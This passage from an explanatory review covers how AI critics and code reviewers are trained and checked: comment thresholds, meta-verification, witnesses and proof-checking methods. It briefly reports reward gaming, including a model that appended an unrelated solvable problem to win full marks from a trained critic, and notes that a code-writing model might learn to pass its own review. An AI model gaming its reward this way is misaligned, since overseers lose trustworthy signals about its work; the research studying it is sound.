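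The researchers looked for the gap that Saunders and colleagues had measured, and found cases where the reverse was true. They trained a classifier to tell whether someone had altered a program. In the 10 percent of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time. Writing out an objection can evidently lead a model to faults that a yes-or-no judgment misses. Developers who send a program to a critic only when a classifier flags it would miss those bugs.

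### Choosing how many passages to criticise

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. To adjust this balance without retraining the critic, McAleese and colleagues had it write many critiques of the same program and selected one.

The search starts by forcing the critic to quote a passage, then samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds, this produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

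reward score + *w* × number of highlighted passages

where *w* is a weight that the developers choose. Suppose a short critique highlights two passages and has a reward score of 1.5, while a long one highlights five and has a score of 0.9. If *w* is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, and the search picks the short critique. If *w* is 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, and it picks the long one. The choice changes at *w* = 0.2.

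McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages. The longer critiques were more comprehensive (higher recall) but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems (lower precision). The results above come from the setting with four passages. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection for each setting.

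The rule adds the same bonus for every passage, whether the comment concerns a typo or a security hole. Only the reward score can distinguish the two, and it applies to the critique as a whole. To decide whether a single comment is worth making, a developer needs to know how likely it is to be right and how much it would harm the reader if it were wrong.

### When a comment is worth reading

OpenAI built these costs into the goal of a code reviewer that it trained as part of its coding model, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer, which comments on pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a codebase). They want it to make the comments that maximise

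P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Let *p* be the probability that the comment is right, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. The reader pays *V* in either case. A comment has positive expected value when

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

Expanding the last term and moving everything without *p* to the right gives *p*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, so the break-even probability is

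*p* = (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, perhaps because the author makes an unnecessary change and has to undo it. If missing a fault would waste 120 minutes later, the critic should report it when it is at least 30/140, or 21 percent, sure. If missing the fault would waste only 20 minutes, the critic needs to be at least 30/40, or 75 percent, sure. The next table keeps the time lost to a false alarm at 20 minutes and varies the other two times. "Never" means that checking the comment takes at least as much time as missing the fault would waste.

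| Cost of the fault | 1 minute to check | 10 minutes to check | 60 minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 15% | 21% | 57% |
| 20 minutes | 53% | 75% | Never |
| 10 minutes | 70% | Never | Never |

A critic with a fixed confidence threshold will say too little about serious faults or too much about small ones. Trębacz and colleagues note that even a correct comment about style can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook.

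The table also shows that a critic can report a fault with less certainty if it supplies a witness. If a failing input cuts checking time from ten minutes to one, the critic can report a 20-minute fault when it is 53 percent sure instead of 75. Without a witness, checking can be slow even for an expert. Trębacz, in a talk of the same title, recalled dismissing Codex's comments on old code and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right. But witnesses are not easy to produce. *WitnessGym* (2026) planted bugs in real Java projects and asked coding agents for a running example that exposed each one. The agents found this difficult even when they knew what type of bug to look for.

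The formula has two weaknesses in practice. It needs a realistic value of *p*, and an overconfident critic will comment too often while appearing to follow the rule. It also values each comment separately, although people who have read several false alarms may stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues worry about the second problem because developers bypass noisy tools, and they accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision.

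#### How developers responded

Authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, which shows that they found the reviewer useful enough to act on about half the time. The figure doesn't measure precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the fault is minor, or follow a wrong one because arguing would take longer.

Trębacz and colleagues also found that pull request authors acted on 53 percent of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46 percent of those on pull requests written entirely by Codex. When Codex writes the code, the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, which might overlook its own kinds of mistake or learn to write code that passes its own review. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. But the rates cover only the comments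 the reviewer made, so they would not reveal bugs it consistently missed.

The reviewer could look through the whole codebase and run code, which CriticGPT could not. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. A higher bar for commenting makes silence more ambiguous, because the reviewer may have had suspicions that fell just below the bar.

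### Paying a critic for objections during training

Developers also use automated reviewers to score a coding model's output during training. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these reviewers should differ from those that write reviews for people. In training, catching as many errors as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms, and the reviewer can have extra information about what the task requires. A reviewer that writes for people has to guess what the programmer intended and keep their trust.

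The break-even formula gives the same answer. If no person reads the comment, *V* is close to zero. If a false alarm does as much harm as one lost minute, a 20-minute fault is worth reporting once confidence reaches 1/21, or about 5 percent. False alarms can still do harm, though. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a coding model trained too hard to please such a reviewer may become overly cautious or write in a stilted style.

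Training a critic also requires deciding how much to reward it for objecting. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with two small models that judged short Python functions, half of them with planted bugs. A model could answer "correct" and earn a reward *b* without any check, or answer "buggy" and give an input that it claimed would make the function fail. A "buggy" answer earned *r* if a program confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise.

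A model earns *r* points for a working counterexample and *b* points for approving a function. If its counterexamples work with probability *p*, then on a buggy function it can expect *pr* points from objecting and *b* from approving, so objecting has the higher expected reward when *pr*/*b* is above 1. One of the models started with a success rate of 0.735, so if approval earned 1 point, a working counterexample had to earn more than 1.36. In the experiments, the model ended up approving nearly all of the buggy functions in runs where the ratio was clearly below 1, but in no run where it was above 1.

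Raising the reward for objections further eventually caused false alarms, even though a false alarm never earns a reward, because no counterexample to a correct function can pass the check. At a ratio of 2, both models still approved correct functions about as often as before training, but at a ratio of 3, they approved only 45 and 52 percent of them. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that each large reward for objecting to a buggy function makes the model more inclined to answer "buggy" in general, and the smaller reward for approving correct functions is too weak to offset this.

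*PreciseCoder* (2026) found a related effect in models that repair programs. When the only reward was for passing the tests, models learned to make larger edits and to see bugs in code that was already correct. Adding a reward for small edits that fix the actual fault cut the average edit from 7–15 lines to 3, with about the same share of programs passing. In their reasoning, the models also more often examined individual lines and named the faulty ones. The training used only single-line bugs, but the models also did better on repairs in whole codebases. This is some evidence that a critic can learn to make narrow objections on easy cases and continue to do so on harder ones.

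### What asking for an explanation costs

A developer can get narrow objections from a reviewer without special training, simply by asking for them, but this can make the reviewer's verdicts less accurate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that models that had to explain a problem and propose a fix rejected many more correct programs than models that only had to give a verdict. Averaged over their five models and three sets of programs, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 41.9 to 60.7 percent.

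*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and audited the programs' labels. The effect remained but was much smaller. With the audited labels, the models wrongly rejected 10.6 percent of correct programs when giving only a verdict, and 16.0 percent when they also had to explain and fix. Two stronger models, tested separately, showed increases of only about 2 percentage points.

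Many of the remaining false alarms turned out to be right. Farrag investigated the programs labeled correct that reviewers had rejected, and found real defects in 39 more. In 29 of those cases, a reviewer had named the defect. If that reviewer had answered only "incorrect", it would have been counted as wrong, because nobody would have known what to test. With these labels corrected, the two false-alarm rates fell to 3.7 and 5.9 percent. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag checked the rejected programs most closely and could have missed defects in the others.

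Farrag used the corrected rates to estimate what a team would see in 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy:

| | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Bugs located by the explanation | – | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | – | 9.2 |

The models caught almost every bug whether or not they were asked for an explanation, and AI judges found that 99.5 percent of the explanations for buggy programs identified the planted bug. Asking for an explanation did not make the models suppress correct suspicions, a possibility raised by the gap in Saunders and colleagues' experiments. The functions were short and their bugs were easy for the models to catch, so a gap could still appear on harder work.

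About 25 percent of the rejections in the first column are false alarms, compared with about 35 percent in the second. The second kind of review may still be better if its explanations save enough checking time. Suppose again that a false alarm wastes 20 minutes on top of the checking. If a located fault takes 10 minutes to check, rejections save time on average when the developer would lose more than about 26 minutes to a missed bug. If a bare verdict leaves the developer searching for 30 minutes, that threshold rises to about 47 minutes. With these invented times, the explanation is worth the extra false alarms. Farrag did not time any developers, so the real tradeoff is unknown.

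A false alarm can waste a developer's time, and accepting the proposed fix can also break a working program. Among the programs that still counted as correct after the corrections, 29 percent of the fixes broke the program or failed to run.

### Reviewers in use in 2026

Companies have since published figures on how people respond to their reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check one another's findings before the programmer sees them. This is a form of meta-verification, which means checking that the faults in a critique exist. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The system reported issues in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of changes shorter than 50 lines.

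Anthropic's 1 percent and OpenAI's 52.7 percent do not show that either reviewer is more precise, because an engineer who ignores a wrong comment without marking it makes Anthropic's figure look better and OpenAI's look worse. The true share of correct comments probably lies between what the two measures suggest. Neither company has reported how many bugs its reviewer missed in daily use.

OpenAI has also tried to make its reviewer more selective by telling it what matters in a particular codebase. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes short rules that a team writes and stores next to the code they cover. For example, renaming an internal message in Codex would break another product that listens for the old name, even though the change looks like a harmless cleanup. With a rule about such messages, the reviewer can object to the renaming, cite the rule, and suggest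 keeping the old name or adding a compatible new one.

In OpenAI's tests, reviewers with rules made 98 percent of the required objections, compared with 58.3 percent for reviewers without them. The tests also included safe changes that resembled violations, to see whether reviewers would leave them alone, but Srikanth doesn't report how often they did. Broad rules easily led to unnecessary comments, and rules worked better when they covered a small area and said what was still allowed.

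In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) independently measured how often AI reviewers miss bugs. They collected 1,000 changes to public software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers saw each change and the surrounding codebase but weren't told there was a bug. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

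The bugs that McAleese and colleagues had set aside are still harder to catch. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. The reviewers did much worse on another 800 changes from two large private codebases, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines.

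Across six leading models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but they identified the actual bug in only 56.2 percent. In roughly a quarter of all runs, then, the reviewer commented on the right file but missed the bug.

Yang, He and colleagues also tested a prompt that asked for more findings, ranked by severity, instead of only the important ones. This works somewhat like the search over CriticGPT's critiques, with the model's own ranking in place of the reward score. The prompt raised the share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol named in its first five comments by about 5 percentage points, at a similar cost, but barely changed it for Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews. They counted only the known bugs that reviewers found, not false alarms, so the longer reviews may also have contained more false alarms.

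Sometimes the models endorsed the faulty code instead of just failing to mention the fault. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the programmer's comment and description said it worked as intended. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

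## Checking that the reported faults are real

A reviewer can be right to reject a code change even if it comments on the faulty file but misses the bug. If training rewards only the verdict, this reviewer gets the same reward as one that found the bug, and so does one that made up its objection. OpenAI discouraged made-up objections in CriticGPT by having people rate critiques, but experts need far longer to rate critiques of difficult proofs. Several groups have therefore used models to check other models' objections.

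### Rewarding the faults as well as the score

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs and checks them. They began with the checking. Experts scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a critical gap. The critic reads a proof, summarises the faults it finds, and gives a score on the same scale. If the critic's score is *s*′ and the experts' score is *s*, the critic earns

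R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This is multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the response contains both an evaluation and a score, and 0 otherwise.

Neither factor depends on whether the reported faults exist, so Shao and colleagues added a third, which comes from meta-verification:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A second model, the meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the critique. It gives the critique 0 if none of the reported faults is real, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are or if the critique reports none. It lowers a 1 to 0.5 if the critique contains inaccurate wording or gives the proof a score that doesn't match the faults it lists.

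Take the earlier proof that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6. Its only fault is the missing condition in step 3, so suppose the experts score it 0.5. Five correctly formatted critiques would earn the following rewards:

| Critique | Score given | Reward without R_meta | R_meta | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real fault | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault in step 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
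| Finds the real fault and invents another | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds the real fault but scores it as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without meta-verification, the critique that invents a fault receives twice the reward of the one that finds the real fault but exaggerates its consequences. Meta-verification reverses that order. However, the exaggerated score reduces the second critique's reward through both R_score and R_meta. The critique that exaggerates then receives less than one that finds nothing, although it would be more useful to the author.

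#### Training the meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues first trained a critic on scores alone. Experts then rated its critiques by the meta-verification rules, and the meta-verifier was trained on these ratings. The meta-verifier lists the problems it finds in a critique and rates it, and its reward is higher the closer its rating is to the experts'. Nobody checks the list, so the meta-verifier can also receive the full reward for a correct rating with invented reasons. This matters less than it did for the critic, because only the meta-verifier's rating enters the critic's reward.

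Training with the full reward raised the average quality of critiques on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before, so testing its verdicts alone would not have shown the improvement.

The quality figures come from the same meta-verifier that the critic was trained to score well on, though, so some of the rise may reflect the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The average also includes critiques that report no faults, which can get a 1 even when the proof is wrong, so the critiques that did report faults may have been worse than the averages suggest.

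#### Missed faults and accepted steps

The meta-verifier checks only the faults a critique reports. A missed fault lowers the reward only if it leads the critic to give the wrong score. A critic can therefore earn full marks after finding only one of two fatal errors, as on ProcessBench.

The critic is also prompted to discuss the key steps or those it doubted, and to explain why the correct ones are correct. This discussion could form part of a scope statement. But the meta-verifier is told not to assess positive comments about the proof, reasonable or not. A critic could therefore report one fatal error, defend another faulty step as sound, and still earn full marks. The reward discourages false alarms much more directly than wrongly cleared steps (faulty steps the critic said it did not dispute).

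### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The critic writes *n* separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a fault *m* times. A critique counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm its findings.
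3. The procedure looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no critique reported a valid fault, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the procedure discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose the critic writes eight critiques and *k* is 2. Five critiques approve the proof, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both of the harshest critiques, the proof gets 0. A majority vote would wrongly approve the proof because most of the critiques missed the fault.

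Repeating the critique helps when the critic finds a fault only occasionally. If each critique has a one in five chance of finding a subtle error, the chance that at least two report it is about 50 percent with eight critiques and 93 percent with 20. The procedure also relies on the meta-verifier, whose task is easier because it checks reported faults rather than searching for them. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

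The finished system provides some independent evidence that the critic works. It wrote and revised many proofs of each contest problem, stopping if one passed all 64 of the critic's checks. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, so the critic's repeated approval was informative on these problems. However, the grades do not measure how many of the critic's individual objections were right.

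### Requiring a witness

The meta-verifier's job is easier when an objection comes with evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires such evidence in its method for comparing models on questions whose answers people cannot fully check. It defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, meaning evidence sufficient to evaluate the claim. If the claim is that an answer is incorrect, the witness must be checkable using only a local excerpt of that answer.

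The verifier, which can be a person or a model, has a limited budget *B* and applies a procedure to the witness *w*, the question *q* and the answer *a*:

Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

A critique is valid only if the result is "upheld". The definition also requires that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness, which real people and models can only approximate. Marro and colleagues distinguish three types of claim:

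| Claim | Example of a witness | Result if upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness: the answer contains a specific error | A counterexample or a failing test | The answer fails |
| Obscurity: the answer leaves out something needed to check it within the budget | A major claim with no justification | The answer fails |
| Ill-posedness: the question itself is defective | Two readings that lead to different answers | The question is dropped |

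The obscurity claim resembles Huang and Yang's "Justification Gap", since it lets a critic object to missing support without calling the conclusion false.

One critique from the study comes close to a complete narrow objection. The question was about operators, which generalise matrices, and the answer gave a formula for a measure of size that it called the trace norm. The critic described the first two parts as essentially correct but objected that the formula in the third part gives a different measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The difference is easy to check with a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are 3 and 4. Its trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7, and its Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Several models judged the objection valid. GPT-3.5 voted against it, even though it wrote in its explanation that the critic was right.

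Marro and colleagues also set rules for less clear-cut cases. An objection fails if the answer is wrong for a reason other than the one the critic gave, or if the objection concerns only a minor matter, such as inconsistent notation. A critic who makes several claims wins if at least one identifies a material error, so an upheld critique can still contain an invented fault. By contrast, DeepSeek's meta-verifier would give such a critique at most 0.5.

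In the experiment, eight models wrote and answered questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Critics objected to roughly 620 answers. Panels of other models unanimously upheld 566 objections, unanimously rejected 10, and passed 44 to human judges.

Marro and colleagues argue that even weak models can judge such claims. Using GPT-5.4 as the standard, they found that GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7 percent of the questions correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3 percent of critiques. That agreement may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to judge critiques, because the panels upheld about nine in ten objections. If the critiques in this comparison were similar, a judge that upheld everything would also have agreed with GPT-5.4 most of the time. A better test would include many convincing but false objections.

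### Other ways to supervise a critique

A single rating for a whole critique does not show which part is wrong. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, divide critiques into units that each cover one flaw. A unit gives the flaw's location, a description, the criterion it violates, its severity and a suggested revision. In their method, MultiCritique, four models criticise the same response, and GPT-4 sorts each unit into one of seven categories with different penalties:

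| Problem with the unit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Wrong severity | 1 |
| Reasonable but unhelpful suggestion | 1 |
| Wrong criterion | 2 |
| Wrong description of the flaw | 4 |
| Wrong suggestion | 4 |
| Objection to a sound passage | 5 |

GPT-4 then combines the good units into one critique for training. Lan and colleagues also add up each critique's penalties to pair better critiques with worse ones for reinforcement learning. An exaggerated fault carries a much smaller penalty than an invented one. But the penalties apply only to what a critique contains, so a critique that reports nothing has a total penalty of zero.

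#### Matching human key points

To penalise omissions, a developer needs to know roughly what the critique should have contained. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this from human critiques. It trains models to read two responses to a request, write a critique comparing them, and choose the better one. Since there are only two choices, a model will often choose correctly even after writing a bad critique.

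Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples. They used these to train a model that lists the key points a good critique of any pair should cover. Another model compares each new critique with the list and labels every key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

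Suppose there are five key points, and a critique gets three right, omits one and misstates one. Its score is 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted the misstated point as well, the score would have been 6/8, or 0.75, so an omission lowers the score less than a false statement does. The score counts towards the reward only if the model also chooses the better response.

Li and colleagues tested this bonus by removing it from the training of a 12-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.5, which compared the model's critiques with human ones, judged 25.8 percent of the correct choices to have unreliable critiques, up from 17.1 percent with the bonus. On the same dataset, accuracy fell only from 77.7 to 76.7 percent. As with DeepSeek's critic, checking the content improved the reasons more than the verdicts.

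However, Keypoint-F1 counts only the points on the list. An invented fault that matches none of them does not lower the score, and a real fault missing from the list does not raise it. Meta-verification can catch the invented fault, and key points can reveal real faults that the reviewer missed, which meta-verification would not detect.

#### Criticising the whole verification

A checker can also look for missed errors as well as false objections. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) has a model label each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect and then criticise its own labels. The model looks for errors it missed, sound steps it flagged and flaws in its reasoning, then merges its corrections into a final verification. This comes closer than the other methods to checking a scope statement, because the model also reconsiders the steps it accepted.

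Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues used the results to train process reward models, which they tested on ProcessBench. Training on single verifications gave an F1 of 63.9, and adding self-criticism raised it to 65.8. Having the model verify each solution 16 times independently and taking a majority vote on every step gave 67.5. The vote used more computation, so its higher score does not show that self-criticism is less efficient. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the majority vote matched their labels 89 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a single verification.

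### When the checker shares the critic's blind spots

Repeated checks work best when their mistakes are independent. Suppose a checker confirms one in five invented faults. If it makes these mistakes at random, a majority of five checks will confirm an invented fault about 6 percent of the time. But if it confirms the same fifth every time, the majority will still confirm 20 percent of invented faults, however many checks are run.

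In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained one model to be both critic and meta-verifier, and the proof writer started as a copy of the critic, so all of them might accept the same false lemma. If the proof writer then uses it, no critique objects and the automatic procedure labels the proof 1. If a later critique correctly rejects the lemma and scores the proof 0, its reward is 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, so training would discourage the critic from reporting the error. Experts could catch this by checking a sample of the proofs that the procedure approved.

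Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Marro and colleagues' experiment, people saw an objection only when the panel failed to agree, so a mistake that every judge made would never have reached them. To look for errors the critics had missed, Marro and colleagues took answers that no critic had successfully challenged and had GPT-5.4 compare pairs that answered the same question. It judged 4.2 percent of the pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. For pairs from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4 percent. Those models may have made very few errors, or they may have made the same ones, since two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

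Training can also make a checker's weaknesses more harmful, because it reinforces any behaviour that earns a high reward. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own 16 solutions. After 150 training steps, its performance collapsed because it had learned to give identical wrong answers. In another experiment, a trained critic supplied the reward, and the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The critic judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while the model's accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. Strict rules about solution format prevented this.

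A witness can reduce reliance on a model's opinion, but many criticisms of ordinary writing have none. Lan and colleagues instead tested whether following a critique led to a better response. This gave them a second check on GPT-4, which had written some of the critiques and judged all of them. Four smaller models revised each response with the critique GPT-4 had preferred and, separately, with the one it had ranked lower. Lan and colleagues kept the pair for training only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. They judged revisions by exact answers for mathematics problems and with a reward model for other tasks.

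Reinforcement learning with this filter raised the critic's average quality score from 5.71 to 6.07 on a ten-point scale. Training on GPT-4's unfiltered preferences instead lowered the score from 5.71 to 4.84. GPT-4 also assigned these scores, though it had human-written critiques for reference.

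## Finding the gap in a written proof

An objection is easiest to trust when a computer can check it completely, which formal proof checkers such as Lean allow in mathematics. Lean is a language in which people or models write statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program to check every inference. When a line fails, Lean reports that line, the assumptions available there and what remains to be proved. When every line passes, the theorem is true, but only as the file states it.

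Step 3 of the earlier divisibility proof was that a number divisible by both *a* and *b* is divisible by *ab*. This rule is false, so no Lean proof of it can pass. Lean would accept a proof that it is false, because 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. The author would then have a counterexample that needs no further judgment.

### Why Lean does not settle most objections

Most proofs are in ordinary language, so a disputed step has to be translated before Lean can check it. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the Lean statement may differ from the written one. A model translating step 3 might add the condition that *a* and *b* share no factor, and Lean would then approve a step that is false as written. Second, Lean may check too large a piece of the argument at once. A strong prover given only the premises and conclusion of the divisibility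 proof could go through the six possible remainders and succeed without using step 3.

A failure in Lean is ambiguous too. The proof search may have run out of time, or the author may have left out a detail that no reader needs, such as why one of three consecutive integers is even. The mathematician William Thurston (1994) wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the standard of completeness for a computer program is "a couple of orders of magnitude higher" than mathematicians' standard for a valid proof. He also described how mathematicians learn from other papers in their field which facts they may use without proof. Whether a missing argument is an omitted detail or a gap therefore depends partly on the reader.

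AI systems can now write Lean versions of research results, but readers still have to compare these with the written proofs. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, give a clear example. Their AI agent worked on a problem of Paul Erdős about a quantity *h*(*n*), and its written proof shows that

*h*(*n*) ≤ *n*^(1/2) · exp(*C*√(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. The Lean version proves that the exponent 1/2 is right, but not this explicit bound, which rests on the written proof alone. Schmitt and colleagues say so, and their note is in effect a scope statement for the Lean file.

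*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) asks human reviewers for similar statements. It examines ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs, and considers separately whether the papers match the Lean files. It argues that readers need to know which arguments a reviewer reconstructed, which results the reviewer accepted from the literature, and which questions remain open.

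### Pseudo-Formalization

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep the structure of a formal proof but write it in ordinary language. Their method uses existing models without further training:

1. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules, such as lemmas and propositions. Each module gives its premises, its conclusion and its proof, and cites the other modules it relies on. The prompt forbids the model to repair anything. A second check compares the rewrite with the original, and the model tries again if they differ.
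2. A verifier reads one module at a time. It assumes that the cited modules are correct and asks whether the proof establishes the conclusion. If not, it describes the fault and says whether it is a genuine gap, an acceptable elision or a local repair.
3. A third model, the calibrator, compares the reported faults with the original proof. It discards faults that only the rewrite contains, adds any that the verifier missed, and gives each one a location in the original.
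4. The process runs several times, and the final report includes every fault that any run found.

One flawed olympiad solution shows why the modules help. An early proposition proved that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader of the original solution had to remember the proposition's exact wording, while the verifier had it beside the lemma's proof.

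Barkallah and colleagues tested Pseudo-Formalization on Hard2Verify, which contains 200 model-written proofs for olympiad and Putnam problems with a label for every step. They compared it with having the same model read each proof whole. After eight runs, both approaches had found about 90 percent of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer sound steps.

When the calibrator had to accept every reported fault, the results were worse than the ordinary reader's, which suggests that many objections applied only to the rewritten proof. Asking about each original step separately, without rewriting the proof, did not explain the gain either. That version needed six runs, or about 56 model calls per solution, to find as many errors as one reading of the whole solution.

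Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. Even after eight runs, both approaches missed roughly 40 percent of these errors and reported several others per paper that matched no correction. Some of the unmatched reports may be real errors, because authors don't announce every mistake they find.

Some authors also noted how the error affected their main results. One wrote that the proof of Lemma 5 was wrong and that the main result might not be true. Another had corrected Lemma 4.1 and said that the main results were unchanged. The answer key lists only "Lemma 5" and "Lemma 4.1", so a critic gets the same score whether or not it identifies how the error affects the main results.

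A smaller test that also required the right reason used First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second batch, in which mathematicians refereed the solutions blind. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) lists the four possible ratings: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, and rejected.

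Barkallah and colleagues took 16 proofs, containing 24 errors, from these solutions. In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization found 66 percent of the errors with a precision of 77 percent. The ordinary reader found 54 percent with a precision of 76 percent. The difference is about three errors. The same model, GPT-5.5, wrote the critiques, compiled the answer key from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched it. The ordinary reader's prompt also prohibited comments on the parts of the paper that were fine, which rules out a scope statement.

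### What counts as the same place

For the research papers, Barkallah and colleagues had to decide when the error location a critic gives matches the author's. Suppose the proof of Theorem 1 contains Lemmas 1.1 and 1.2, and the fault is in Lemma 1.2. The author's correction may mention the lemma or only the theorem. Their Strict rule requires the critic to name the same result as the author, while their Inclusive rule also allows something inside that result, such as Lemma 1.2 when the author mentions only Theorem 1.

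| Author's label | Critic's location | Strict | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1.2 | Lemma 1.2 | Hit | Hit |
| Lemma 1.2 | Proof of Theorem 1 | Miss | Miss |
| Theorem 1 | Proof of Theorem 1 | Hit | Hit |
| Theorem 1 | Lemma 1.2 | Miss | Hit |
| Theorem 1 | Lemma 1.1 | Miss | Hit |

A critic that answers "the proof of Theorem 1" therefore scores a miss if the author named the lemma and a hit if the author named only the theorem, although the fault is the same. When the author's label is broad, the Strict rule penalizes a critic for being more precise than the answer key. The Inclusive rule avoids this but also gives credit to the critic in the last row, which objected to a sound lemma.

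Barkallah and colleagues prefer the Inclusive rule and use it for their main results. On a subset of 35 papers, Pseudo-Formalization beat the ordinary reader under both rules, and by more under the Strict one. How often a critic is counted as finding the right place also depends on the rule, and neither rule checks the critic's reason for objecting.

### FaithSieve

Wang and colleagues' system, FaithSieve, does use Lean, but only as evidence about single inferences. It looks for the first wrong step of a written proof as follows:

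1. A model splits each step into smaller inferences. For each one, it records what the proof has established so far, what it is trying to show, and how the inference changes either of these.
2. The model rates how suspicious each inference looks, from 0 to 1. FaithSieve takes the earliest one rated above 0.6 and up to six inferences before it.
3. For each of these, the model writes down exactly what has to be true. If the proof splits into cases, for instance, the cases must cover every possibility.
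4. The model translates this claim into Lean, and a separate check scores how faithful the translation is.
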